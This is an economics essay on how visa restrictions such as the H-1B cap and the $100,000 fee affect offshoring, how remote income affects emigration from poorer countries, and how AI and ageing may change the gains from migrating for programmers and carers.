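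Companies often say they will move jobs abroad if they can't get visas. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, tested whether they do. She combined government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals, covering 1994 to 2014, with records of the H-1B visas companies requested and received. The surveys record how many people each company employs in each foreign country.

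Her first test uses a sudden cut in the number of visas. Congress had temporarily raised the yearly limit to 195,000, and companies never used them all. In 2004 the limit fell back to 65,000, and companies have hit it every year since. (Congress later added 20,000 visas for people with American graduate degrees.) The cut should have affected companies that relied on H-1B workers much more than those that didn't. In simplified form, Glennon's equation is:

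log of foreign employment = β × visa dependence × after 2004 + fixed differences between firms, countries and years

Glennon measured a company's visa dependence by dividing the number of H-1B requests it made in 2001 by its American workforce. After the cut in H-1B visas, foreign employment grew 27% more at the most dependent companies than at companies that had requested no visas. The effect was clear only among the heaviest users, which had made at least 16 requests per 1,000 American employees.

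Until 2005, foreign employment at the heaviest visa users had grown no faster than at other companies, which makes it less likely that they were planning to expand in India anyway because its software industry was booming. The result also held when Glennon compared companies in the same industry with similar patent records. The companies most dependent on visas were also 6% more likely to start research in a country where they had done none before.

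The second test uses the lotteries of April 2007 and April 2008, which Clemens also used to study pay. For each company, Glennon subtracted the visas it received from the visas it had requested and divided the shortfall by its American workforce. A shortfall of one percentage point raised the growth rate of foreign employment by 12 to 16%. Chance decided much of the shortfall, so a boom in India is a less likely explanation here. But the shortfall also depends on how many visas a company wanted, which is not random, and some companies request more than they intend to use. Glennon accounts for the number of requests.

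In an early version of the study, Glennon put the effect at 0.3 jobs abroad for every unfilled H-1B position and called this a probable lower bound, partly because it left out companies that entered a country for the first time. In the later version, Glennon estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every rejected visa, while the most globalised companies hired 0.9. The gap between companies makes sense, because a company that already has an office in Bangalore can hire there without setting one up first.

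The new jobs went mainly to India, China and Canada. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) explains that India and China had supplied many of the workers whom companies could no longer bring in, while Canada is nearby and has looser rules for skilled immigrants. Microsoft opened an office in Vancouver, three hours from its headquarters near Seattle. An Indian engineer who took a job there still migrated, but to Canada instead of the United States. The number of jobs moved abroad therefore overstates how much remote work replaced migration.

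The study shows that when visas are scarce, companies hire staff abroad in place of some of the migrants they would have brought in. It doesn't track the people whose applications failed. A rejected applicant may have taken the new job in Bangalore, found work in London, or stayed in her old position while the company hired someone else. The surveys also don't show whether the foreign job paid more than a local one. If it paid an ordinary Indian salary, she would still have gained as much by moving.

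It is harder to say what would happen if remote hiring became cheaper while visa rules stayed the same. A company that treats remote hires as an alternative to visas would want fewer visas. But 450,000 people compete for 85,000 visas, so demand would have to fall by about four-fifths before any went unused. Until then, remote work could reduce the number of applicants without reducing the number of people who move.

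### Work that needs both migrants and offshore staff

*Immigration, Offshoring, and American Jobs* (Ottaviano, Peri and Wright, 2013) models how companies divide an industry's less skilled work among immigrants, native workers and workers abroad. In the model, immigrants do the simplest tasks, natives do the most complex, and companies send the tasks in between abroad. If offshoring becomes cheaper, companies also send abroad some tasks that immigrants and natives had done. Immigrants take over tasks mainly from workers abroad when hiring immigrants becomes cheaper. Data on 58 American manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2007 broadly supported the model.

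Lower costs can still create enough work to make up for the tasks that move offshore. Suppose an industry has 100 units of work, of which migrants do 20, offshore workers 30 and natives 50. Offshoring then becomes cheaper, so migrants do 15, offshore workers 40 and natives 45. If lower prices let the industry sell a third more, migrants do 20 units again. Ottaviano, Peri and Wright found that immigration raised native employment overall, while offshoring had no clear effect on it.

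The main result of this evidence is that migration and offshoring compete for tasks, although it is often cited to show that they grow together. Glennon points out that the evidence comes largely from manufacturing, where companies can spread production around the world more easily than research. A later study of British service companies by the same three economists found that immigrants reduced offshoring to their home countries but increased exports to them. The export result fits better with the idea that migrants help companies do business across borders.

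Where migrants come from can also matter. Glennon cites a study by William Olney and Dario Pozzoli, who found that immigration reduced offshoring overall but that immigrants from a particular country increased offshoring to that country. For example, an Indian manager in Copenhagen may know which firm in Pune can do a job, so the company sends the work there instead of to Poland.

The strongest case that migrant and remote workforces grow together comes from the Indian IT industry. At the company Clemens studied, nearly every team with people at the client's office also had people in India. Suppose an engineer in New Jersey learns what the client wants and passes work to four programmers in Delhi. If she can't get a visa and nobody can replace her, the company may lose the contract and all five jobs, but the programmers keep theirs if the company can do her work over video calls.

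Glennon's data leave out Indian outsourcing companies, which are the largest applicants for H-1B visas. For them, a rejected visa might reduce offshore employment instead of increasing it. The average of 0.4 therefore can't be applied to the whole H-1B programme.

### The American measures since 2025

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B workers entering the country. A month later the immigration service said that the charge did not apply to people already in the United States who changed from another visa, such as a student visa, according to *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs* (Clemens 2026). This exempted many H-1B hires, because American companies typically recruit H-1B workers from American universities.

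In June 2026, federal judge Leo Sorokin struck down the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). Sorokin ruled that the administration could not raise the fee this way without approval from Congress (Wiseman, *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to put the ruling on hold (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump nevertheless extended the order for another year in September (Jacob, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*, 2026).

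Meanwhile, the administration tried again to impose a fee. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, proposes charging $103,265 for every new H-1B petition that counts toward the yearly limit. Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that universities and other employers outside the limit would not pay. Unlike the first fee, this one would apply to foreign graduates of American universities whom private companies want to keep.

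The Department of Homeland Security expects its proposed H-1B fee to raise $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing 103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). That is almost exactly the $103,265 fee multiplied by the annual cap of 85,000 visas, so the department is assuming that companies will still use every visa.

The first fee is a poor test of how employers respond. It lasted less than nine months before the court struck it down, and it exempted many applicants. People who won the March 2026 lottery could not start work until October, four months after the ruling. Researchers also have to wait years for survey data on multinationals' foreign employment.

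Sponsorship of green cards, which allow permanent residence, was also suspended at large technology firms in 2026. This may affect workers' choices more than the fee does. In the first version of his paper, Borjas suggests that the chance of a green card may matter more to H-1B workers than the extra pay they earn while on the visa. An engineer with no prospect of staying permanently can count on an American salary for only about six years, so she has less time to recover the costs of moving.

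### Would firms pay $100,000?

George Borjas, a Harvard economist who worked at the White House when it introduced the first fee, argues that many companies would pay. His revised estimate is that new H-1B workers earn about 15% less than Americans of the same age, sex and education in the same occupation, industry and metropolitan area. In his model, a company hires the H-1B worker if:

H-1B pay × (1 + hidden cost) × R + fee ≤ native pay × R

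R converts six years of pay into its value today. The hidden cost is negative if the H-1B worker is more productive than the native worker. Suppose a native worker earns $125,000 and an H-1B worker earns $106,250, with no hidden cost. The company saves $18,750 a year by hiring the H-1B worker, which is worth about $105,000 over six years at a 3% discount rate, so it would barely be willing to pay a $100,000 fee.

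Borjas applied the rule to people whom companies hired between 2021 and 2024, using a range of assumptions about hidden costs. Companies would still have hired 45 to 64% of them with a $100,000 fee. The number of migrants might not fall, because if half of 450,000 entrants dropped out of the lottery, 225,000 would still compete for 85,000 visas. The fee would mainly change who came, since companies would give up on lower-skilled applicants first.

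In the first version of the paper, Borjas also let companies move the jobs abroad, which he assumed would save an average of 25% of a native worker's pay. With this option, the fee that raised the most revenue fell from $181,000 to $113,000 in the middle scenario, but companies still used all 85,000 visas. A 25% saving is small for a job that moves to India, where pay is far lower. But a company that sponsored a visa despite a cheaper option abroad presumably had a good reason to want the worker on site. Borjas dropped this calculation from the revised paper. He wrote in a footnote that anyone who models offshoring would have to explain why so many native jobs stay in America despite the savings.

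Ozimek and He, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, dispute the pay gap on which the argument rests and put it at about 5%. They say that Borjas's first version compared several years of H-1B pay with a single, later year of native pay, and compared the neighbourhoods where H-1B workers had their offices with those where native workers lived. They found that H-1B workers aged 22 or 23 earned over 20% more than similar natives, and that H-1B workers earned less only from about age 34.

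After also accounting for how long people had worked for their employer, Clemens found a pay gap of 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero. That comparison still used base salaries for H-1B workers but total earnings for natives, including bonuses, company shares and second jobs. After correcting for this difference, H-1B workers earn roughly 6% more than natives. Clemens argues that with this premium in Borjas's model, the best fee would be zero or even a small subsidy.

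Borjas accepted some of the criticisms but still found a wage gap of 15.5%, or 12.6% after allowing for time in the job (Borjas, in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*). Borjas argues that He and Ozimek matched the wrong years, because people who win the lottery in March 2023 receive most of their first year's pay in 2024. Borjas also checked for second jobs, but this made little difference. His summary of the changes doesn't mention bonuses or shares, which can be a large part of pay at technology companies.

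The size of the pay gap is therefore unsettled, but Borjas's conclusion about demand depends on it less than the dispute suggests. He estimates that about a third of H-1B workers cost more than comparable natives, yet companies hired them, so those companies must value something besides cheap labour, perhaps rare skills. Nobody knows how much they would pay for it, because no American government has charged such a fee for long enough to find out.

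Borjas's forecast is also compatible with Glennon's findings. Companies that refuse to pay the fee could hire abroad, as multinationals did after 2004, while other companies use the visas they would have used. If companies still used all 85,000 visas, the fee would mostly change which companies offshore jobs, with less effect on the total number of jobs offshored. That total would rise more clearly if the fee left visas unused.

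### Offices in India and a tax on outsourcing

Multinationals employed about 1.9 million people in more than 1,700 global capability centres in India in the 2024 financial year, according to Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, and the consultancy Zinnov. The centres' revenue had grown from about $40 billion to $65 billion in five years, or roughly 10% a year. All of this growth came before the $100,000 fee, so the fee cannot have caused it.

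Even a fee high enough to stop all new H-1B hiring would add fairly few jobs to these centres. At Glennon's average of 0.4 jobs per rejected visa, losing 85,000 visas a year would create about 34,000 jobs abroad annually. If all of those jobs went to centres in India, they would equal less than 2% of the centres' workforce, or about 4% at the rate for the most globalised companies. The effect could accumulate over several years, but cheap skilled labour and experience with remote teams probably matter more.

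Company statements are weaker evidence than these numbers, because companies have a reason to exaggerate when lobbying for visas and many that consider a move never make it. In 2017 Amazon said it was considering placing workers in other countries because of American immigration policy. In a 2019 survey by Envoy, an immigration services firm, 38% of companies said they were thinking about expanding to Canada. Glennon cites both, and her results show that companies do act on such threats to some extent.

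Congress could also make remote hiring abroad more expensive. The HIRE Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025, would put a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for work that benefits American consumers. It would also stop companies from deducting those payments from taxable profits. For the engineer in the earlier example, the tax alone would raise the cost of hiring her in India from $50,000 to $62,500.

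The tax would then offset most of the visa fee's effect on the choice between a visa and a remote hire. With both in force, her presence would have to be worth about $75,200 a year to justify the visa, compared with $71,000 under ordinary visa fees and no outsourcing tax. Also losing the deduction would more than make up the difference, leaving the visa more attractive relative to remote work than before either measure. But both ways of hiring her would cost more, so the company might hire an American or leave the job unfilled.

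## Whether remote income keeps people at home or helps them leave

If an American company hires an engineer in Bangalore because it can't get her a visa, she may still want to move. Her new salary gives her less reason to leave, but it also helps her save for the move, and the job puts her in touch with people who could hire her abroad. She may also learn that colleagues in Seattle earn three times as much for similar work.

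The decision rule includes the higher pay at home but leaves out the savings. Suppose the developer in Johannesburg needs $12,000 for the visa, the flight and a deposit on a flat before her first payday in London. She saves $2,000 a year from her local salary of $20,000 and would save half of any additional pay.

| Remote hours sold in the year | Income at home | Yearly gain from moving | Time to save $12,000 |
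|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 6 years |
| 1,200 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 21 months |
| 1,800 | $45,000 | −$5,000 | 10 months |

With 1,200 hours of remote work, she can leave four years sooner and still gains by going. With 1,800 hours, she could leave within a year but has no financial reason to. A moderate remote income is therefore the most likely to help someone leave if lack of money was stopping them, as it often is even for skilled workers. In 2024 Britain raised the health surcharge that most migrants pay up front to £1,035 a year, so a five-year visa cost £5,175 before any other fees.

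### Do people leave as poor countries grow richer?

Economists have long debated whether rising incomes across a whole country keep people at home or help them leave. Middle-income countries have more emigrants relative to their population than very poor ones, even though higher pay at home should give people more reason to stay.

In *The Emigration Life Cycle*, Clemens (2020) counted the people from each developing country who were living abroad, roughly once a decade from 1960 to 2019. Emigrants in rich countries equalled 0.8% of the home population where average income was about $1,000 a year, adjusted for purchasing power, and 8.2% where it was $10,000, roughly the level of Jordan or the Philippines. Above that level, the share fell. The share still rose from 0.7% to 5.3% when the smallest quarter of countries was excluded, so small islands with many emigrants don't explain the pattern.

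But a country with an income of $10,000 per person may always have had more emigrants than one with $1,000, perhaps because it is closer to Europe. *Higher economic growth in poor countries, lower migration flows to the OECD* (Benček and Schneiderheinze, 2019) found that poorer countries are on average 4,744 kilometres from an OECD country, compared with 3,872 for other countries outside the OECD. They are also three times as likely to be landlocked and less likely to have colonial ties with a rich country.

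Both studies followed the same countries over time, which removes differences of this kind. The table shows how much emigration from the poorer countries in each study changed with a 1% rise in income.

| What the study counted | Comparing different countries | Following the same countries |
|---|---|---|
| People living in rich countries, 1960–2019 | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| People leaving for 16 OECD countries each year, 1980–2014 | +0.8% | −0.5% |

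The top row comes from Clemens and the bottom row from Benček and Schneiderheinze. Both find that comparing countries exaggerates the effect of growth, but they disagree about whether growth raises or lowers emigration. Leefmans, Oomes and colleagues (2021), in *A Reappraisal of the Migration-Development Nexus*, agree with Benček and Schneiderheinze. In their data for 1970 to 2020, emigration declined in the 44 countries that rose from low to middle income.

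Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Benček and Schneiderheinze relate national income in one year to the number of people who leave the next year. A building boom can persuade a bricklayer to stay another year, while decades of growth may give his children the schooling to find work abroad. Their main sample also covers only the 54 countries whose income stayed below $7,000 throughout. This excludes countries such as China and Thailand, where Clemens found that emigration rose as the economy grew. Neither point is conclusive, because the effect of income on emigration stayed negative when Benček and Schneiderheinze included richer countries, and Leefmans and colleagues had 50 years of data.

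Clemens's estimates also depend on whether they include worldwide trends. For emigration to all countries, a 1% rise in income went with a 0.35% rise in emigrants. This fell to 0.15% when Clemens removed changes that affected all countries at once. Clemens considers that test too strict, because worldwide changes account for about half of the variation in income within countries, and removing them discards part of the effect. Still, the smaller estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. The evidence looks too weak to support the claim that growth always raises emigration from poor countries or the claim that it reliably reduces it.

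### Why remote income is different from growth

Clemens's explanation for the rise in emigration matters more for remote work than its exact size. His model of the choice can be written as:

log of (people who leave ÷ people who stay) = α × (foreign pay − home pay − cost of moving)

Here α measures how strongly people respond to money. If only home pay rises, fewer people leave. But whatever raises home pay may also raise what a worker could earn abroad. Suppose a worker earns $2,000 at home and could earn $10,000 abroad, and another year of school raises her pay by 10% in either place. After that year, she earns $2,200 at home and could earn $11,000 abroad, so the gap widens from $8,000 to $8,800. If a remote job instead raises her home pay by the same $200 and teaches her nothing, the gap narrows to $7,800.

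Growth also changes how many people belong to the groups that tend to leave. In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 900 have little schooling and emigrate at a rate of 1%, while 100 have finished secondary school and emigrate at a rate of 6%, so 15 people leave. Pay then rises and the rates fall to 0.8% and 5%, but half the adults now have secondary schooling. As a result, 29 people leave, even though each group has become more likely to stay. If remote work had lowered the rates without changing anyone's schooling, only about 12 people would have left.

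Clemens tested whether richer people emigrate more because they can afford the fare or get past visa rules. Between 1850 and 1914, Europeans crossing the Atlantic faced few legal barriers but much higher transport costs than later migrants. Their emigration rose with income in much the same way as that of later migrants, so Clemens doubts that fares or visa rules explain a large part of the pattern. He attributes the pattern to more schooling, large generations of young adults and the move from farms to cities. A remote job changes none of these quickly, so remote income should hold down emigration more than general economic growth does.

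Remote income also reaches few people. If it raised a poor country's average income by 2%, Benček and Schneiderheinze's estimate implies that about 1% fewer people would leave for OECD countries, while Clemens's estimate implies that about 1.5% more people would live in rich countries. Both changes are small, but the effect on remote workers themselves could be much larger, because many of them have the schooling that makes emigration likely.

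In low-income countries, people preparing to emigrate had incomes 30% higher than other people's, according to *Migration from Developing Countries* (Clemens and Mendola, 2020). The paper used surveys from 99 countries that included 7,013 people making costly preparations to leave, such as applying for a visa. Schooling and other recorded traits accounted for incomes 14% higher, and unrecorded traits for incomes 12% higher. This comparison can't show that higher income made anyone leave, since an ambitious person may both earn more and want to go.

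### Cash and the boat to Mayotte

An experiment in Comoros, a poor island country off East Africa, avoids this problem. A public works programme offered randomly chosen households up to $320 for their labour. *Cash Transfers and Migration*, by Gazeaud, Mvukiyehe and Sterck, found that the programme raised international migration from 7.8% to 10.8%. The extra migrants went to Mayotte, a neighbouring French island where output per person is about ten times as high. Most Comorians can't get a visa, so migrants pay smugglers $230 to $1,150 for a place in a small fishing boat, and thousands have died on the way.

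The effect was concentrated among households with few savings, which suggests the money paid for the crossing. It was also concentrated among cautious households, perhaps because a failed attempt would no longer ruin them. The programme had no clear effect on borrowing.

The programme could have kept people in Comoros by paying only for work done there, but each household chose which adult would do the work, and the workers tended to be different people from the migrants. Gazeaud and colleagues contrast this with a rural employment scheme in India that reduced short-term migration within the country because people had to give up paid work to leave.

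A remote job could keep one member of a family at home and help another leave. A woman who earns $1,000 a month from foreign clients has a good reason to stay in Lahore, and her savings may pay for her brother to move to Dubai. A survey that tracked only remote workers would record that she stayed but miss her brother's move.

The Comoros result probably overstates how much cash increases emigration among typical remote workers. A few hundred dollars can buy a place on a boat to Mayotte but not a work visa for Germany, and people with office skills are rarely as poor as the Comoros households. Benček and Schneiderheinze describe research by Samuel Bazzi in Indonesia, where unexpected rises in income increased emigration from poor rural areas and reduced it from the most developed ones. Most people with remote jobs are more like those in the developed areas.

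### What people learn online

Internet access seems to make people want to emigrate even when it doesn't make them richer. *Mobile Internet Access and the Desire to Emigrate* (Adema, Aksoy and Poutvaara, 2022) combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup interviews of 617,402 people in 112 countries from 2008 to 2018. It compares changes within 2,120 districts as 3G, the first mobile networks with fast internet, spread.

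When coverage rose by 10 percentage points, the share of people who wanted to emigrate permanently rose by 0.27 points, from an average of 22%. The share planning to go within a year rose by 0.09 points, from 2.8%. In a country of 10 million adults, going from no coverage to full coverage would lead 270,000 more people to want to leave permanently and 90,000 more to plan to go within a year.

Phone companies might have built networks first in places where more people were already starting to want to leave. To account for this, Adema and colleagues predicted the spread of 3G from the 2G networks that existed in 2006. This gave a larger estimate of the effect, 0.98 percentage points for each 10-point increase in coverage, but with a wide margin of error, from 0.11 to 2.03.

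Household incomes did not improve with coverage, so the study comes close to measuring the effect of information alone. The desire to leave rose most among people who had nobody abroad to rely on, and showed no clear change among those who did. Adema and colleagues infer that people use the internet to learn what a relative abroad could otherwise tell them, such as how to find a job and a flat. In lower-middle-income countries, which include India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, the effect appeared only among the richer half of people. For the poorer half, better information may have confirmed that they had little chance of getting into another country.

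Leaving is much harder than wanting to leave, but Adema and colleagues also found that actual emigration rose in Spanish municipalities as 3G arrived. But Spaniards can work anywhere in the European Union without a visa, so the result may not apply to a Nigerian who wants to move to London.

Most remote workers had internet access long before they found a foreign client, so the job gives them more specific information than they already had. A programmer in Nairobi may learn what her London colleagues earn and which firms sponsor visas. She may also hear how much of their pay goes on rent and decide she is better off staying.

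The studies of growth, cash and 3G did not follow remote workers, so they show that each channel can affect migration but not which is strongest for someone with a foreign client. A better test would offer remote jobs to a random half of qualified applicants, then check several years later which of the applicants and their relatives had moved abroad.

### Learning a trade that travels

Remote work can also affect migration by changing what people study, even before they have a foreign client. Khanna and Morales found that the prospect of an H-1B visa drew Indians into computer science. The visa cap kept many of them from getting one, and their skills helped build an Indian IT industry that eventually exported more than America's.

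Remote jobs could strengthen this incentive by letting people who never get a visa earn more from the same training. Suppose that a computing degree costs a student $15,000 in fees and lost wages, and gives her a one in ten chance of a visa worth $100,000 to her. The degree brings in $10,000 on average, which is less than it costs. If the nine in ten students who don't get a visa could find remote work worth an extra $10,000 each, the average return would rise to $19,000 and more people would enrol.

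The effect of extra programmers on migration depends on visa rules. They would make the US H-1B lottery more crowded without increasing the number of winners. But Germany sets no yearly limit on its main visa for graduates, the EU Blue Card, which requires a sufficiently well-paid job offer. More qualified programmers could therefore lead to more migration there, even if each had less to gain by moving than before.

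### Reasons to leave that pay doesn't cover

A worker in Johannesburg who works remotely for a London employer doesn't get the protection of London's police or the right to a British passport. South African police recorded about 45 murders per 100,000 people in 2022–23, compared with about one in England and Wales. Some people would move to be safer even if they earned less.

The decision rule can include such reasons as an extra term, N, the yearly amount that a worker would pay for the things only the other country offers:

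Gain = A − C − max(L, r × h) + N

The developer who sells 1,800 hours a year loses $5,000 by moving to London. If she values its safety and its schools at $8,000 a year, she gains $3,000. (The pain of living apart from her family is already part of C.)

Remote income can buy substitutes for some of these things. She might pay for a private school, health insurance and a flat in a guarded building, which would reduce N. She can't buy a reliable court system or the right to live in another country if her own becomes dangerous. If she works as a contractor, she probably has no sick pay, and her work for a London client earns her no British state pension.

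Remote income is especially hard to substitute for the benefits that migration can bring to children. A remote job raises a parent's pay only while the client keeps her on. Moving to a richer country can give her children an education that employers there recognise and, eventually, the right to work there without a visa. These benefits can last beyond the parent's own working life, and parents may accept lower pay to secure them.

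Family ties can also keep people at home. A woman caring for her elderly father may have turned down jobs abroad, and a remote job lets her earn more without leaving him. Remote work can also make it easier for a woman to follow a husband who has found work in another country, because she can keep her clients.

Online information may also strengthen motives for leaving other than pay. Adema and colleagues found that people became less satisfied with their government as 3G spread. Higher pay would not necessarily change the minds of people who want to leave for that reason.

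### Taking the job along

A remote job can make people more mobile because they no longer need to find work where they want to live. A Ukrainian designer who fled in 2022 could have kept her foreign clients, while a shop assistant who fled to Poland would have had to look for a new job there.

Digital nomads move by choice, often to save money. An American who earns $6,000 a month and moves to a city where prices are 40% lower can buy what $10,000 would have bought at home.

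Far more people call themselves digital nomads than hold digital nomad visas. MBO Partners, an American company that serves independent workers, estimated that 18.1 million Americans described themselves as digital nomads in 2024. Many travel only within the United States, and others work abroad for a few weeks as tourists. Portugal, one of the most popular destinations in Europe, issued about 2,600 digital nomad visas in the first year after its scheme began in October 2022. Even if a hundred countries each issued visas at that rate, they would admit only about 260,000 people a year, less than 1% of the roughly 35 million who migrated in 2023.

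The income requirements exclude most freelancers from poor countries. Portugal requires four times its minimum wage, which came to €3,480 a month in 2025. A freelancer who charged the median platform rate of $18 an hour and worked 40 paid hours every week would earn about $3,100 a month before fees, too little to qualify. Those who qualify can use their remote income to move without a local job offer. A well-paid Brazilian programmer, for example, could move to Lisbon while working for a company in New York.

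Migrants can also take a rich-country job back home. At the Indian software company that Clemens studied, lottery winners who were back in India earned hardly more than people who had never gone. If an employer lets a returning engineer keep her American job, even at reduced pay, a few years abroad could raise her income for much longer. Remote work would then make migrating more attractive and stays shorter, so more people might move while fewer lived abroad at any one time.

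### From remote hire to transfer

Some remote hires later move to the company's home country, and the L-1 visa provides a route into the United States. It lets a multinational transfer a manager, or an employee with specialised knowledge of the company, who has worked for one of its foreign offices for at least a year. L-1 visas have no yearly limit. The United States issued about 77,000 in the 2019 financial year, nearly as many as the yearly limit on new H-1B visas.

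A job in a multinational's Indian office can be a step towards moving to America, even for an engineer who has lost the H-1B lottery. It gives the company time to see how good she is, and it gives her the year of service required for an intracompany transfer visa. Some of these transfers are not additional migration, since the company may have wanted the engineer in America from the start and hired her in India only while she waited for a visa. Others go to people the company would not have considered sponsoring before working with them.

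Remote workers can count a year on the payroll of a company's Indian subsidiary towards an L-1 visa, but not a year of freelancing for the same company. The workers with the best route to America are therefore often those in offices that pay local salaries, who also have the most to gain by moving.

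## How AI could raise or lower the gain from moving

A programmer in India and a carer in Kenya could both earn far more in a rich country. AI affects their choices differently, because the programmer can sell her work from home and the carer can't. The examples below apply the decision rule to each, mostly changing one factor at a time. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and they leave out the cost of migrating.

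### The programmer

In the earlier example, an Indian programmer could earn $18,500 in a local job, $67,200 working full time for American clients at a third of American pay, or $80,800 in the United States. These starting figures are based on 2002 salaries, adjusted for prices and given in 2009 dollars.

| What changes | Pay in the United States | Best option in India | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
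| Nothing | $80,800 | $67,200 (remote) | $13,500 |
| Clients pay half the American rate | $80,800 | $100,900 (remote) | −$20,100 |
| American pay falls by 20% | $64,600 | $67,200 (remote) | −$2,600 |
| She sells only 40% of full-time hours | $80,800 | $26,900 (remote) | $53,900 |
| She sells 40% of hours and local pay doubles | $80,800 | $37,000 (local job) | $43,700 |
| She sells 40% of hours and American pay falls by 20% | $64,600 | $26,900 (remote) | $37,700 |

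(Some gains differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.)

If better tools persuade clients to pay her half the American rate, she can buy more in India than she could in America, and the financial reason to move disappears. If AI instead does much of the work that clients used to send her, and she sells only 40% of full-time hours, the gain from moving is four times what it was at the start. Her remote income equals an American salary when:

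rate as a share of American pay × share of full-time hours sold = 0.40

If she charges half the American rate, she has to sell 80% of full-time hours. If AI raises her rate by half but cuts the hours she sells by a third, her earnings stay the same.

Freelancers look more likely to lose hours than to earn higher pay, given the recent fall in Upwork postings. Salaried remote employees have a better chance of earning more.

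In the last row, American pay falls but her remote rate stays the same. If clients also cut her rate by 20%, the gain from moving would be $43,100 instead of $37,700. The actual gain would probably be between the two, because Brinatti and colleagues found that freelancers' pay moves by about three-quarters as much as their competitors' pay. In either case, she gains less by moving than she would if American pay had not fallen.

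American programmers' pay might not fall even if AI takes over much of their work. *Demographic change, technology change and migration* (Hirsch, 2026) describes research by Autor and Thompson on two kinds of clerk. Automation took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work, so the job required more expertise and paid more, but employers needed fewer clerks. For inventory clerks, automation took over the more expert parts, so their pay fell and employers hired more of them. If AI changes programming the way automation changed accounting clerks' work, an Indian programmer would gain more by moving to America but would find fewer employers willing to bring her.

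Young programmers may have the most trouble getting an offer. Hirsch reports an ILO finding that generative AI is likely to affect younger and less experienced workers more, while senior staff more often find that it improves their jobs. The workers the Indian software company entered in the H-1B lotteries were about 25 years old on average.

### The carer

Suppose a carer in Nairobi earns $5,000 a year and could earn $30,000 in Germany, after adjusting for prices. That gain of $25,000 a year is typical for people with little schooling who move from a poor country to a rich one, according to *Falling Fertility, Rising Ageing, and Global Labor Mobility* (Pritchett, 2025).

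| What changes | Pay in Germany | Pay in Kenya | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Demand for care raises German pay by 20% | $36,000 | $5,000 | $31,000 |
| Robots lower German pay by 20% | $24,000 | $5,000 | $19,000 |
| Pay in Kenya doubles | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

None of these changes comes close to removing the gain, since German care pay would have to fall by more than four-fifths. Pritchett's figure may be too high, as it is nearly twice the lower bound of $13,700 that he and two co-authors calculated from older wage data. But even with a gain of $13,700, pay abroad would have to fall by almost three-quarters before she did better at home. AI therefore affects her mainly through the number of care jobs in rich countries.

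AI could raise carers' pay without making them more productive. If it makes people richer, they can spend more on looking after their parents, and care homes have to pay more to stop staff leaving for better jobs. Economists call this second effect Baumol's cost disease.

AI could also lower the gain from moving if it destroys the better jobs. Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT, raised this worry in a debate with Pritchett that the Brookings Institution published as *People over Robots* (2023). Johnson said that over the previous 40 years, Americans who lost middle-income jobs to automation had moved into lower-paid work and crowded that part of the labour market. He asked how a country could bring in more migrants for such jobs and still raise the pay of the people already doing them.

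### More old people and fewer workers

Ageing will increase the demand for care however AI develops. Pritchett calculated that if migration stopped, the number of people aged 15 to 64 in 32 rich democracies would fall from 667 million in 2020 to 547 million in 2050, while the number aged 65 and over would rise from 204 million to 315 million. There would be 1.7 people of working age for each older person, down from 3.3. A rise in birth rates could hardly change this, because nearly everyone who will be working in 2050 is already alive.

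In a similar scenario, Oxford Economics' *What if migration were to end?* (2026) puts the eurozone's dependency ratio at nearly 60% by 2060, about nine percentage points higher than with migration. Public finances would also worsen, because fewer people would pay taxes while spending on older people rose.

These projections allow a rough estimate of how much care machines and remote helpers would have to provide. If the need for care grows with the number of people over 65, and carers remain the same share of the workforce, then for every 100 carers the 32 countries have today, they would need 154 by 2050 but have only 82. Machines and remote helpers would have to cover 47% of the hours of care needed to close the gap. The real need may be greater, because a growing share of older people will be over 80.

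Laid-off office workers could also fill the gap. If 5% of workers are carers today, that share would have to rise to 9.4%. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, expects AI to free up far more people than that. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would displace so many jobs that rich countries would no longer need large-scale immigration, except for people with very specialised skills (Bloomberg, *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete*, 2026).

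Karp's forecast is arithmetically possible, since fewer than one worker in 20 would have to switch to care. But a laid-off marketing manager in Munich may not want to wash and lift people for a living. Care homes might have to pay much more to attract her, and then the carer from Nairobi could earn more there too.

A shortage of workers raises the number of job openings more reliably than it raises real pay. *From Root Causes to Shared Gains* (Clemens 2025) points out that fewer workers also produce less, so prices rise and wages buy less. It adds that automation can lift growth only temporarily if the number of people producing new ideas is shrinking. That argument is weaker if AI can produce new ideas too.

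Africa will have 800 million more people of working age by 2050, according to *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces* (Pritchett, 2026). *The Global Labor Market and the End of World Population Growth* (Leibbrandt and Lam, 2025) calculates that the continent needs two million new jobs a month to keep up with the growth of its workforce. If it doesn't get them, competition for work will hold down pay in Nairobi, and the carer will have even more to gain by leaving.

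### Office jobs and in-person jobs

In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey summarised by Hirsch, employers expected demand to shift from office work towards in-person work over the next five years, though not in every occupation. The jobs they expected to grow most included farmworkers, delivery drivers, builders, shop assistants, food workers and nurses. Those they expected to shrink fastest included administrative assistants and several kinds of financial worker, but also cashiers, cleaners and security guards, who work in person. Migrants do a lot of cleaning, so not all of these changes would help them. Employers' expectations may also have changed since the survey, because AI has improved a great deal.

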